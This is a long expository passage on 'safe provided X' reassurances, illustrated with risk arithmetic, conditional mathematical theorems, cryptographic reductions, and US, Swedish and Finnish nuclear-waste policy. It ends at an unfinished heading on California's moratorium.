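# Conditional reassurances in technology debates: "safe provided X" when X is the unsolved problem

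## What a conditional reassurance says and where the risk goes

A *conditional reassurance* is a claim that a technology is safe, or safe enough, provided a stated condition holds. An example is "Nuclear power is safe, provided we find a permanent place for the waste." Companies, regulators and scientists have given such reassurances about reactors, engineered microbes, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence. Many are sound, but in others the condition is itself the unsolved problem. The claim can then be true even though the danger remains or has shifted to another person or a later date.

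The *condition* (X) is whatever follows "provided", and the safety claim depends on it. It can be a device, an institution, a way of behaving or a scientific result. The *holder* of the condition is the person or body that would have to make it true, and is often not the speaker. For example, a power company can offer the reassurance about waste while depending on a government to open the repository.

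We can conclude "safe" from such a sentence only if we have both the conditional ("if X, then safe") and evidence that X holds. Someone *discharges* the condition by showing with evidence that it holds, and *drops* it by speaking or acting as if "safe provided X" meant simply "safe", without having shown X.

A true conditional can leave a listener knowing nothing about the actual risk. Suppose an expert packed one parachute and a child packed another. "The jump is safe provided the parachute opens" is true of both, so it doesn't help the jumper choose between them. The problem is starker in classical logic, where a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true whatever comes after the "then". The jumper does learn what to inspect, which is useful as long as somebody then inspects it.

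People also drop conditions when they quote a reassurance. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual task, would be the last invention humanity need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers frequently leave out the condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop where Good had a comma. Good's condition is also odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. As Barrat reads him, Good did not expect people to know how to do this themselves.

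One protection against dropping the condition is a *gate*, a rule that forbids going ahead until somebody has met the condition. Without a gate, a technology can operate for years with only a conditional reassurance that it is safe.

### The risk formula

What a listener usually wants to know is the total risk, and that has two parts:

total risk = P(X holds) × harm if X holds + P(X fails) × harm if X fails

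P stands for probability. The second product is the *failure branch*, which covers what happens if the condition does not hold and how bad that is. A conditional reassurance addresses only the harm if X holds and leaves the other three quantities unspecified.

Here is an invented example. A chemical plant has a new kind of filter, and its owner puts the chance of a serious leak at 0.1%, provided the filter works. Engineers think there is a 90% chance that it will work. If it does not, the chance of a serious leak is 20%. The branch in which the filter works contributes 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09%, and the failure branch contributes 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The total is 2.09%, about 21 times the figure the owner quoted, and some 96% of it lies in the failure branch. The owner has told no lie. Changing one number at a time (all still invented) shows which of them matter:

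| Chance that the filter works | Leak risk if it works | Leak risk if it fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 20% | 2.09% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 20% | 2.045% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.095% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.299% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |

Halving the quoted figure barely changes the total risk, while halving the chance that the filter fails nearly halves it. Even at 99% confidence in the filter, the true risk is three times the quoted one. In the last row, the filter is no more reliable than before, but its failure does little harm, perhaps because the plant now has a containment wall, and the quoted figure is off by a factor of only about two. An unreliable condition is tolerable when its failure would do little harm, but the calculation must still include that failure. In 2012, a United States appeals court found that the nuclear regulator had mistakenly left out the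 possibility of failure in its assessment of nuclear waste.

The same arithmetic applies to the rarely stated condition that the safety argument contains no mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagined a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

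If the argument behind a middling risk estimate is flawed, the correct figure might just as easily be lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so practically any other number would be higher. The correction also matters much less for ordinary risks, since doubt of this size might move a quoted 10% to 10.001%, a negligible change. No argument can rule out its own failure, but two independent arguments for the same conclusion are less likely to both be wrong.

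The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme case. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no odds for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Even if the argument behind that number were almost absurdly reliable, with a one in a billion chance of a flaw and a one in a billion chance of disaster if there were one, the total risk would be about 10<sup>-18</sup>. That is still negligible, but it is 10<sup>22</sup> times the number from the talk. The collider may well have been perfectly safe, but quoting such a small probability added nothing to the reason for thinking so, which was the quality of the physics.

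### Conditional theorems

None of this makes conditional claims suspect in themselves. Mathematicians have long published theorems marked "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". This 1859 conjecture implies a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime that never gives a wrong answer if a generalized form of the hypothesis is true.

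Number theorists did not accept decades of numerical evidence as meeting the condition, and they have good reason to be strict, because a pattern can hold in every tested case and still fail outside the tested range. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case up to 10<sup>19</sup>. Yet mathematicians have proved that it is too low somewhere near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* recounts.

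On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, that met the condition. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which number theorists use to study primes in regularly spaced sequences. Every theorem that assumed either of these, including Miller's, now holds unconditionally, but theorems that assumed something stronger are still conditional.

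The mathematicians' checks on the proof illustrate what discharging a condition involves. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it within a day on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in different languages, accepted the result. Rubinstein also searched all the source files for hidden conditions, meaning anything that could bring in an unproved assumption, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

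Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, which so far is still conditional. Its second version derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses, proves none of them outright, and marks what it takes from the Lean code. The guide therefore gives a conditional version of a theorem that is unconditional in another document, and a reader of either can tell which version it is.

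A condition can also turn out to be false. Computer scientists had built a large body of results on two hypotheses about speed. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, which the textbook method solves in time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>. The other concerns all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, which takes time proportional to *n*<sup>3</sup>. Under these hypotheses, no method could lower either exponent, and researchers inferred that many other problems must be slow as well. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, but the hypotheses had ruled out any such reduction in the exponents, so both were false.

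The conditional theorems are all still true, but "If the 3SUM hypothesis holds, this problem needs quadratic time" is no longer a reason to think the problem slow. For example, the fastest known method for checking whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line still takes quadratic time, but whether a faster one exists is now open. Other results were unaffected. A lower bound on the work of keeping a matrix inverse up to date, with exponent 1.528, relies on a family of related conjectures that the new algorithm refutes only in a range far from the one the bound uses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could determine, result by result, what was affected because earlier papers had named the hypothesis they relied on and, where it mattered, the range.

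The condition was always stated, so nobody had been misled, but stating it did not make it more likely to hold. Researchers had come to regard one closely related problem as among the most reliably hard in the field, and the new algorithm quickly solves a special form of that problem.

A machine that runs while its safety condition is still unsettled exposes people to harm if the condition fails. A conditional theorem doesn't carry this risk, because its condition can stay unproven for a century without hurting anyone, and if it turns out to be false, mathematicians only have to rewrite some papers.

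### Relocated risk and easier problems

Cryptography falls between the two, because people trust their money and messages to theorems whose conditions nobody has proved. Most security proofs are *reductions*, which show that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be intractable, such as finding the factors of very large numbers. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) write in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that such proofs are only as good as the assumptions they rest on.

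This only moves the worry from the cipher to the factoring problem, but that is a much better place for it. Factoring is a single, sharply stated problem that mathematicians have attacked in public for decades, whereas a new cipher may have had a few months' attention from a few people. One well-studied assumption can also support many schemes at once. The cryptographer Ran Canetti defended the method itself in his slides *It's Not The Assumption, It's The Reduction*. He imagined a proof that P equals NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the proof gave no actual method for solving such problems, and factoring stayed as hard in practice as before, security by reduction would still work even though a background belief of the whole field had been proved false.

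Reduction in this sense is real progress, but at first glance it can look very similar to *relocated risk*, which is risk moved to another party, time or part of a system without anyone showing that the total has fallen. A power station that builds a taller chimney cleans the air in its own town, while the sulphur falls as acid rain on a forest elsewhere. The town's pollution figures improve, but nobody knows whether the total has changed unless someone measures the effects downwind.

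The formula gives a way to tell the two apart. Replacing one problem with another counts as progress if it lowers the chance that X fails, or the harm if it does, by more than it adds elsewhere. In computer science, it is sometimes possible to calculate how much progress on one problem carries over to another. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used reductions to turn their new algorithm into faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Researchers, including Vassilevska Williams, had earlier designed those reductions to show that problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could say how much of the gain remained after each step, with a half remaining at one and a third at another. Claims about technologies rarely come with numbers like these, but the speaker can at least give a reason for thinking the new problem is easier than the old one.

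Sometimes the condition only restates the original problem. Goldwasser and Kalai warned of cryptographic assumptions that are hard to separate from the schemes they support. In the extreme case, a scheme is proved secure on the assumption that nobody can break it, which is a valid proof but doesn't make the scheme's users any safer.

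## United States nuclear waste: safe provided a repository opens

For about half a century, American regulators have licensed nuclear power plants in the expectation that the federal government will open a permanent repository for their waste. It has not yet done so. Opponents have repeatedly challenged this expectation in court, and the judges' opinions detail how regulators defended it as the forecast opening dates slipped.

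The waste is *spent fuel*, the uranium rods that a reactor can no longer use efficiently after four to six years. When the rods leave the reactor, they are hot and radioactive enough to kill someone nearby within minutes. The plant puts them in racks at the bottom of a deep pool of water, which cools them and absorbs the radiation. After at least five years, it can move them into *dry casks*, steel containers inside a thick shell of concrete and steel. The fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, so experts agree that it should end up in a *geological repository*, a mined facility deep underground where rock and engineered barriers keep it away from people and groundwater.

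### The waste confidence findings

Most early American plants had small pools for spent fuel, because their designers expected to ship the fuel away once it had cooled. Some was to be reprocessed to extract the reusable uranium and plutonium. But in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing out of concern about the spread of plutonium, and there was no disposal site, so the pools began to fill. Vermont Yankee's had room for 600 fuel assemblies (bundles of rods), and without more space the plant would have had to close in August 1978. The two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota shared a pool for 198 and would have had to close by the following spring. The plants' owners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, for permission to pack the assemblies more tightly, up to 2,000 at Vermont Yankee and 687 at Prairie Island. The Commission agreed after its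 staff examined the safety of the new racks, but the staff had not examined what would happen if the fuel never left.

Opponents argued that the pools might become permanent waste dumps by default. The Commission had already addressed this issue when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked it in 1977 to stop licensing reactors until it had definitely established that disposal was safe. The Commission refused, saying that Congress had never required such proof, but added that it "would not continue to license reactors if it did not have reasonable confidence" in eventual safe disposal. Meeting this condition required only the Commission's own confidence, and one commissioner, Peter Bradford, objected that no evidentiary hearing had tested the claim. Sweden and California, by contrast, passed laws that made new reactors wait for a waste solution.

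In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit appeals court let the Commission settle the matter for all plants at once, since the prospects for disposal were the same for each. But it sent the case back for the Commission to determine whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–2009, when the two plants' licences would expire, and, if not, whether there was reasonable assurance that the fuel could stay safely at the plants after that. The court remarked that any answer could only be a prediction. It left the permissions in force because suspending them would in effect have shut the plants down.

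The Commission took five years to reply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Waste Confidence Decision* (1984) gave five findings, each expressed as "reasonable assurance":

- Disposal in a mined repository is technically feasible.
- One or more repositories will be available by 2007–2009.
- Plants and the government will manage the waste safely until then.
- Fuel can stay in storage safely for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expires.
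- Further storage will be available if plants need it.

The second finding gave the date the court had asked about. The Commission had some reason for optimism, since Congress had just passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set a timetable for a repository and provided a way to fund it. An industry group told the Commission that the Act alone was a sound basis for confidence. Public interest groups replied that the Act had many ambiguities, and that the Energy Department and the Commission's staff already disagreed about what one of its siting provisions required. The Commission conceded that its decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years until a repository opened.

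In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to a single site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Three years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) moved its forecast to the first quarter of the twenty-first century and lengthened the interval between reviews to ten years. It explained that naming a year so far ahead would suggest a precision it did not have. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that scientific panels still saw large gaps in the knowledge needed for disposal. The Commission answered that a repository needed no major breakthrough, only more data about particular sites and designs. It was probably right about the engineering. Finland has since built a repository, and the obstacle in the United States was mostly political.

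The Energy Department applied to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2008 and withdrew the application in 2010, after a change of president and years of opposition from Nevada. In December 2010 the Commission replaced its date for a repository with the words "when necessary".

| Year | When the Commission expected a repository | How long it considered storage safe after a reactor's licence expires |
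|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years, counted the same way |

In 1984 the Commission forecast that a repository would open in about 25 years, and in 1990 it forecast up to 35. Both forecasts have failed. In 2010 it estimated that construction would take 25 to 35 years from whenever the government decided to build, which sets no date that could be missed.

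In the 2010 rule, which is attached to New York, Vermont and Connecticut's *Petition for Judicial Review of Administrative Agency Action* (2011), the Commission argued that any date for a repository would have been premature because choosing a site involved political and social problems outside its control. Meeting the condition was up to the rest of the federal government. But a repository became "necessary" only when storage at the plants could no longer be counted on to be safe, and the Commission itself judged when that would be. It had just moved that point back by 30 years, and if the repository was late again, it could find that one was not necessary yet.

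### Licences that could not reopen the question

Every new or renewed reactor licence relied on these findings. The Commission's regulations did not require the environmental review for a licence to discuss the possible effects of spent fuel after the licence expired. Under the 2010 rule, reviews of individual plants also would not consider whether disposal would ever be available. People living near a reactor could contest matters specific to that plant, but not the general conclusion that disposal would eventually be available for its waste.

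It made sense to decide the question once, because the country had about a hundred reactors and holding a separate hearing on the future of Yucca Mountain for each would have wasted a great deal of time. But any mistake in the general finding would carry over into every licence. The Commission also maintained that the finding did not authorize any reactor and therefore did not need a full environmental study of its own. Together, these two positions meant that no stage of the process had to include a study of what would happen without a repository. The Commission had stated the condition openly in its general decision, but in each licensing case it could proceed as if the condition had been met.

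### The 2012 ruling

Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose reservation adjoins the Minnesota plant, challenged the 2010 decision and won. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit judges shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" that the government could overcome the political barriers to a repository, but they based their ruling on a simpler fault in the Commission's reasoning.

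The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. The Commission said its finding was not a major action because it did not license anything. The court disagreed because the finding settled part of every future licensing decision. The Commission therefore had to prepare either a full environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment that convincingly showed no significant impact.

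The Commission claimed to have done the shorter assessment. Under the Act, an agency has to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It can skip the second part only when the chance is "remote and speculative", which the court took to mean effectively zero. The Commission had found only "reasonable assurance" of a repository, which is a much weaker claim. Someone who is 90% sure that a repository will open could fairly claim reasonable assurance while still allowing a one in ten chance that it won't. (The figure is only an illustration, as the Commission gave none.) A chance of that size is far too large to ignore, so the Commission had to work out what would happen if no repository ever opened, which it had not done.

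The Commission replied that it had already covered the subject in Table S-3, which lists the environmental effects that one reactor adds through the whole life of its fuel, from the mine to disposal. But it had compiled the table on the assumption that a repository would exist, so the figures did not cover the effects of having none. The Commission also objected that a fuller analysis would be an "abstract exercise". The court thought the Commission had misunderstood what it needed to study, which was the effects of having no repository rather than those of the repository itself. The judges wrote that the Commission "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic ...". Without one, spent fuel would seemingly stay at the plants permanently.

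The D.C. Circuit found similar gaps in the claim that fuel could safely stay at the plants for 60 years after a licence expired. Some pools had already leaked into groundwater. The Commission reasoned that these leaks had done negligible short-term harm to health, but this did not show that leaks over another 30 years would also be harmless, because the past ones might have been harmless due to local conditions or luck. The Commission also pointed to its inspections. The court gave it credit for these, but held that having inspectors on duty was no substitute for a scientific finding about the pools.

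The other danger was fire, since fuel can burn if a pool loses its water and exposes the rods to air. The Commission had studied the probability of a fire in some depth and found it very low, but had not examined the consequences. The court held that it had to weigh both. The court also rejected the challengers' view that any risk above "remote and speculative" required a full impact statement, holding that a shorter assessment might still be enough if the combined risk was very small.

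Harnett (2013), in *New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, welcomed the ruling as a correction to earlier cases in which courts had deferred too readily to the Commission, though legal scholars could reasonably disagree about how closely judges should supervise a technical agency. Because of the ruling, the Commission suspended final decisions on reactor licences and renewals for two years while it redid the analysis. A new study was enough for licensing to resume, even though the country still had no repository.

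### The 2014 rule and the 2016 ruling

The Commission finished the study, a full environmental impact statement, in August 2014 and issued a new rule about "continued storage" instead of "waste confidence". According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Replace Waste Confidence Decision, Ends Licensing Suspension*, the Commission lifted the suspension at the same time. The study covered the possibility that no repository would ever open and the fuel would stay in storage indefinitely. As before, the conclusions applied to every licence. A challenger could reopen them in an individual case only by persuading the Commission that special circumstances justified a waiver.

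States and environmental groups sued again and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) upheld the rule in an opinion by David Sentelle, who had also written the 2012 opinion. The challengers objected that the Commission had still not put a number on the chance of never finding a site. The court accepted a discussion in words, because the regulations required numbers only where practicable and the challengers had not shown how to calculate one. The challengers also objected that the estimates of harm did not cover the worst cases. The earthquake data covered about 70% of reactor sites, and the Commission admitted that an accident could do more harm at the most densely populated sites than its figures showed. The court still found the analysis thorough, even if imperfect.

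This ruling is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. The judges asked only whether the Commission had been "arbitrary or capricious". That test gives an agency wide latitude on technical matters, so an agency can pass it and still be wrong. The court advised opponents of the policy to take their concerns to Congress.

The study of storage without a repository was also conditional. The Commission assumed that plants would empty their pools within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life, that somebody would replace the dry casks every hundred years, and that institutions would keep control of the fuel forever. The first assumption is well supported, because regulations already require it, pools cost more to run than casks, and closed plants have so far emptied their pools sooner. The second is probably cautious, because the Commission expects casks to last longer than a century.

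The third is much harder to support with evidence. The Commission acknowledged that a loss of institutional control would be "catastrophic", but judged the chance "remote", partly because storage sites are highly visible and a government would be unlikely to abandon them. The court found this reasonable, and for the next few decades it certainly is, but over long periods even a remote chance adds up. If the chance of losing control of a site were 0.1% in any century (an invented figure), the chance of losing it at least once would be about 1% over a thousand years and nearly 10% over ten thousand. A late failure would do less harm than an early one because the radioactivity declines, and a later government might regain control, but nobody has experience of an institution that lasted ten thousand years.

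The 2014 rule was an improvement because the Commission had finally studied what would happen if no repository opened. But its reassurance for that case depended on people guarding and repackaging the fuel for as long as it is dangerous, and most of those people have not been born yet.

### Dry casks

The nuclear industry has a good reply to much of this. It argues that the lack of a repository doesn't make nuclear power unsafe, because dry casks can hold the fuel safely for a very long time. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2015), joined the second lawsuit to defend the rule.

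The record so far supports this. American plants have used dry casks since 1986, with no known release of radiation that harmed the public. The casks have few ways to fail, since flowing air cools them without pumps or electricity, and they hold only fuel that has spent years cooling in a pool. The Commission found that they degrade slowly, and Harnett, who welcomed the Commission's defeat in 2012, reports that experts consider them the safest temporary storage available. Delay even has some advantages, because fuel becomes cooler, less radioactive and easier to handle with age.

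If this is right, the repository matters less to safety than the 1984 waste confidence findings implied. A missed opening date is still quite likely, but with good casks the harm is small, since the immediate result is another row of containers on a guarded concrete pad. The findings would then have addressed the wrong question, because safety for the next several decades depends on the condition of the casks, which inspectors can check today, and hardly at all on when Congress agrees on a site.

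This argument is strong for fuel in casks, as long as somebody looks after them. But in 2012 only about a quarter of the country's commercial spent fuel was in casks. The rest was in pools, where the court's concerns about leaks and fires applied. Experience with casks also covers only about 40 years, a tiny fraction of the time the fuel remains dangerous, and no plant has yet had to replace its casks on the 100-year schedule that the Commission assumed.

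The delay also shifts the remaining risk to communities near reactors, which had expected temporary storage followed by removal. Some now have fuel beside a plant that no longer produces electricity. Until a repository opens, these communities and their descendants bear the risk, though it may well be small, and smaller than the risk of moving the fuel in a hurry.

### The position in late 2026

The government has been paying for the delay. Under the 1982 Act, the Energy Department was supposed to start collecting spent fuel from the plants by 1998. It never did, and the plants' owners sued for breach of contract. One large owner, Exelon, settled for reimbursement of its storage costs, which it estimated at $300 million if collection began by 2010 and up to $600 million if it began in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Taxpayers bear the cost, because the money comes from the Judgment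 Fund, the federal account that pays legal claims against the government. By 2021, the government had paid owners roughly $9 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The office counted 75 sites in 33 states where operating or closed power plants were storing the fuel.

The stock of US nuclear waste has kept growing, to more than 95,000 metric tons, and could nearly double in the coming years, according to Patteson (2026) in *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*. The Yucca Mountain repository remains unfinished and abandoned.

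In January 2026 the Energy Department invited states to volunteer, offering to support "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses" that would bring together several parts of the nuclear industry, including reprocessing and waste disposition. Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. On 28 July the department signed memorandums of understanding with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. According to BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026), the five states were willing to accept waste from around the country in return for federal help with nuclear development. Nevada fought for decades to keep the waste out, so this is a notable change, but the memorandums are not binding.

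By early December the department had chosen three of the five to begin drafting host agreements: Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma (Patel 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). A campus for reprocessing or storage would not by itself meet the original condition, because reprocessing leaves radioactive waste that still needs permanent disposal. If the government decided in 2027 to build a repository, the Commission's 2010 estimate of 25 to 35 years would put its opening between 2052 and 2062.

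## Sweden and California: laws that made new reactors wait for a waste solution

American regulators licensed reactors on a forecast that the waste problem would be solved, but Sweden and California passed laws that made new reactors wait for a solution. Sweden accepted that its condition had been met after about two years, on evidence that most of the geologists involved reportedly rejected, while California's has still not been met after fifty years.

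### The Stipulation Act

The Swedish law was a compromise within the coalition that took office in 1976, in which the Centre Party opposed nuclear power and the other two parties supported it. Six reactors were soon running and two more were nearly finished. In April 1977 parliament passed the Stipulation Act, which covered any reactor whose owner had not applied for final approval by October 1976. Before loading fuel, the owner had to show "how and where" an "absolutely safe" final storage of the waste could be arranged. The waste could be either spent fuel or what remained after reprocessing, and an owner who chose reprocessing also needed a contract for it.

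In December 1976, before the vote on the bill, the four Swedish nuclear utilities responded to it by setting up a joint project called KBS, from the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety". It delivered its first report a year later. The KBS Project's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979) summarizes the plan. A foreign plant would reprocess the fuel and melt the remaining high-level waste into glass, which would cool in Sweden for about 30 years. Workers would seal each steel cylinder of glass inside 10 centimetres of lead and a thin titanium shell, and lower it into a hole in the floor of a tunnel 500 metres down in crystalline rock. They would pack the space around it with a mix of quartz sand and bentonite, a clay that lets very little water through.

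Buried waste could reach people only through groundwater, so the plan had several barriers. The water would have to pass through the rock and the clay, corrode the metal, and then dissolve the glass, which would lose about a millimetre every 3,000 years. KBS assumed that the canisters would last only 1,000 years, although it expected them to last longer. It calculated that the people worst affected, who would be drinking from a deep well near the repository, would receive at most 13 millirem a year, about a tenth of the natural background radiation in Sweden. They would receive this dose some 200,000 years after the burial. This was a serious safety argument because it estimated the harm after the canisters had failed.

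A second report, in June 1978, covered burying spent fuel without reprocessing it. Its design replaced the titanium and lead with copper canisters surrounded by highly compacted bentonite.

### Refusal and approval

The utilities used the first report to apply for permission to fuel two reactors, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1. On 5 October 1978 the government refused. It accepted the report's methods and conclusions, except that nobody had shown that a suitable rock formation large enough for the waste was available. In the Act's terms, the owners had shown "how" but not "where". KBS had drilled in three areas, but only to establish that suitable rock existed in Sweden, and it did not propose any of them as the site.

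*"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, describes what happened next. The Conservative leader said that the new reactors were now 99% ready to start. Centre Party members were furious, the coalition broke up, and a Liberal minority government took over. The utilities drilled more holes at Sternö, on the south coast, under the supervision of eight geologists. Seven concluded that the rock was unsuitable. The board of the Nuclear Power Inspectorate, made up mostly of politicians, nevertheless voted by a majority that the application satisfied the Act.

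The board approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. The plan called for rock without fissures, and the holes elsewhere had found fissures. The episode became known as the "political boreholes". Folkkampanjen is far from neutral, and the count of seven out of eight is its own. But *Model or Muddle?*, a scholarly chapter on Swedish waste policy, gives the same account of the undrilled rock.

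Folkkampanjen quotes the board defending itself with another conditional reassurance, that the importance of the rock "must not be exaggerated provided that the other barriers are functioning to satisfaction". This has some merit, because a system with several barriers doesn't need each of them to be perfect. But the other barriers were still designs, and the Act required reactor owners to show where the waste could go. Choosing an area with no recorded fissures does little to meet that requirement if nobody has looked for any.

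The inspectorate gave its approval on 27 March 1979. A serious reactor accident in Pennsylvania the next day led Sweden to call a referendum on nuclear power, so although the government also gave its approval in June, the reactors stood idle until after the vote in March 1980. According to Folkkampanjen, the utilities later used the same report to get permission for Forsmark 2 and Ringhals 4. The last two reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, received permission in 1984 based on a third report, KBS-3, which developed the copper design further.

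By then a new law had replaced the Stipulation Act. Reactor owners no longer had to show that they had a solution for final disposal. The law only required the industry to submit a research programme on it every three years for the government to accept.

### Whether a design on paper was enough

The design was legally sufficient. Under the Act, owners had to show that safe storage could be arranged, without having to build it, and the government could decide what counted. Even Folkkampanjen concedes that the approval broke no law. But the design was much weaker as evidence that the waste could be stored safely, as a comparison of the approved plan with the repository Sweden is now building shows.

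| | Plan approved in 1979 | Repository under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Glass left over from reprocessing | Spent fuel, not reprocessed |
| Canister | Steel, lead and titanium | Copper, with an iron insert |
| Packing | Sand mixed with bentonite | Compacted bentonite |
| Site | Sternö | Forsmark |

By 1980, industry and government had both given up on reprocessing, partly because burying the fuel directly was cheaper. The plan that had allowed new reactors to go ahead was therefore obsolete within about a year. Later plans kept its general idea of putting the waste in metal and clay about 500 metres down in old, hard rock. That was an achievement, and engineers should change a design as they learn more. But the type of waste, the canister and the site all had to be replaced, so the original plan had not shown "how and where" in any strong sense.

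The power companies described it with more confidence. The anti-nuclear website nonuclear.se quotes a 1986 statement by SwedPower, which represented three of the companies. SwedPower said that Swedish law required the owner of a new reactor to prove that its waste could be disposed of safely, and that "This proof has been provided by the Swedish utilities". Sweden did not choose a disposal site until 2009.

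From 1980 onwards, drilling teams looking for a site met local protests, and the utilities' waste company, SKB, eventually turned to places that volunteered. In 2009 it picked Forsmark, mainly because the rock there had few fissures, a quality that the inspectorate's board had played down thirty years earlier. SKB applied for a licence in March 2011. By then, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm had published experiments suggesting that water corrodes copper even without oxygen. If they were right, SKB would have to reconsider its safety case, which assumed that copper corrodes very slowly in those conditions. The dispute was still open in 2014, according to *Model or Muddle?*, and the regulator kept asking SKB for more information.

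The government approved the repository in January 2022, and work at Forsmark began in January 2025, as Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) notes. The approval came 39 years after the KBS-3 report, and construction began about 42 years after it. By then, more than 45 years had passed since the government decided in 1979 that the Act's condition had been met. In the meantime, Swedish spent fuel has gone to Clab, a central storage facility that opened in 1985, with pools in a rock cavern near the Oskarshamn plant.

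The Stipulation Act did little to stop reactors from producing more waste. It held up two finished reactors for a while but did not prevent any of the six from starting. It worked better as an incentive, because utilities with expensive reactors standing idle produced a detailed disposal design in a year, and that work led to the method that Sweden and Finland now use. The idle reactors probably also explain why the law's requirement was so easily satisfied. Each month of delay cost the owners money, which put the government under pressure to accept whatever evidence was ready. There would have been less pressure if the law had applied before construction.

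### Finland's repository

Finland has come closest to meeting the condition in full. On 22 October 2026 its government granted an operating licence for Onkalo, a repository for spent fuel on the island of Olkiluoto. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) calls it the world's first such licence. Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish nuclear utilities, may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, roughly 430 metres down. The repository uses the KBS-3 design, which encloses the fuel in copper and iron canisters, surrounded by bentonite clay and hard rock.

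Posiva had much stronger evidence than the Swedish utilities had in 1979. Construction began 22 years before the licence, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), so the Finnish regulator, STUK, could examine tunnels in the actual rock. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, as Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports. The ministry originally asked STUK to give its opinion on the licence by the end of 2023, then repeatedly extended the deadline. STUK gave a favourable opinion in August 2026.

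Posiva has not buried any fuel yet. It still has to finish its commissioning tests, and it may not start burial until STUK has inspected the facility and confirmed that the conditions for safe operation are met. The company has given no start date. It must also send STUK an updated case for long-term safety within ten years of the licence. Burial should continue until the 2120s, after which Posiva will fill and close the tunnels and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the state.

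Nobody can test how a canister behaves over 100,000 years, so part of the safety claim will always depend on models. Finland deals with this by approving disposal in stages, each with its own check. But these stages apply to burying the waste, which Finland's power plants have been producing for decades and still keep in interim storage.

### California's moratorium

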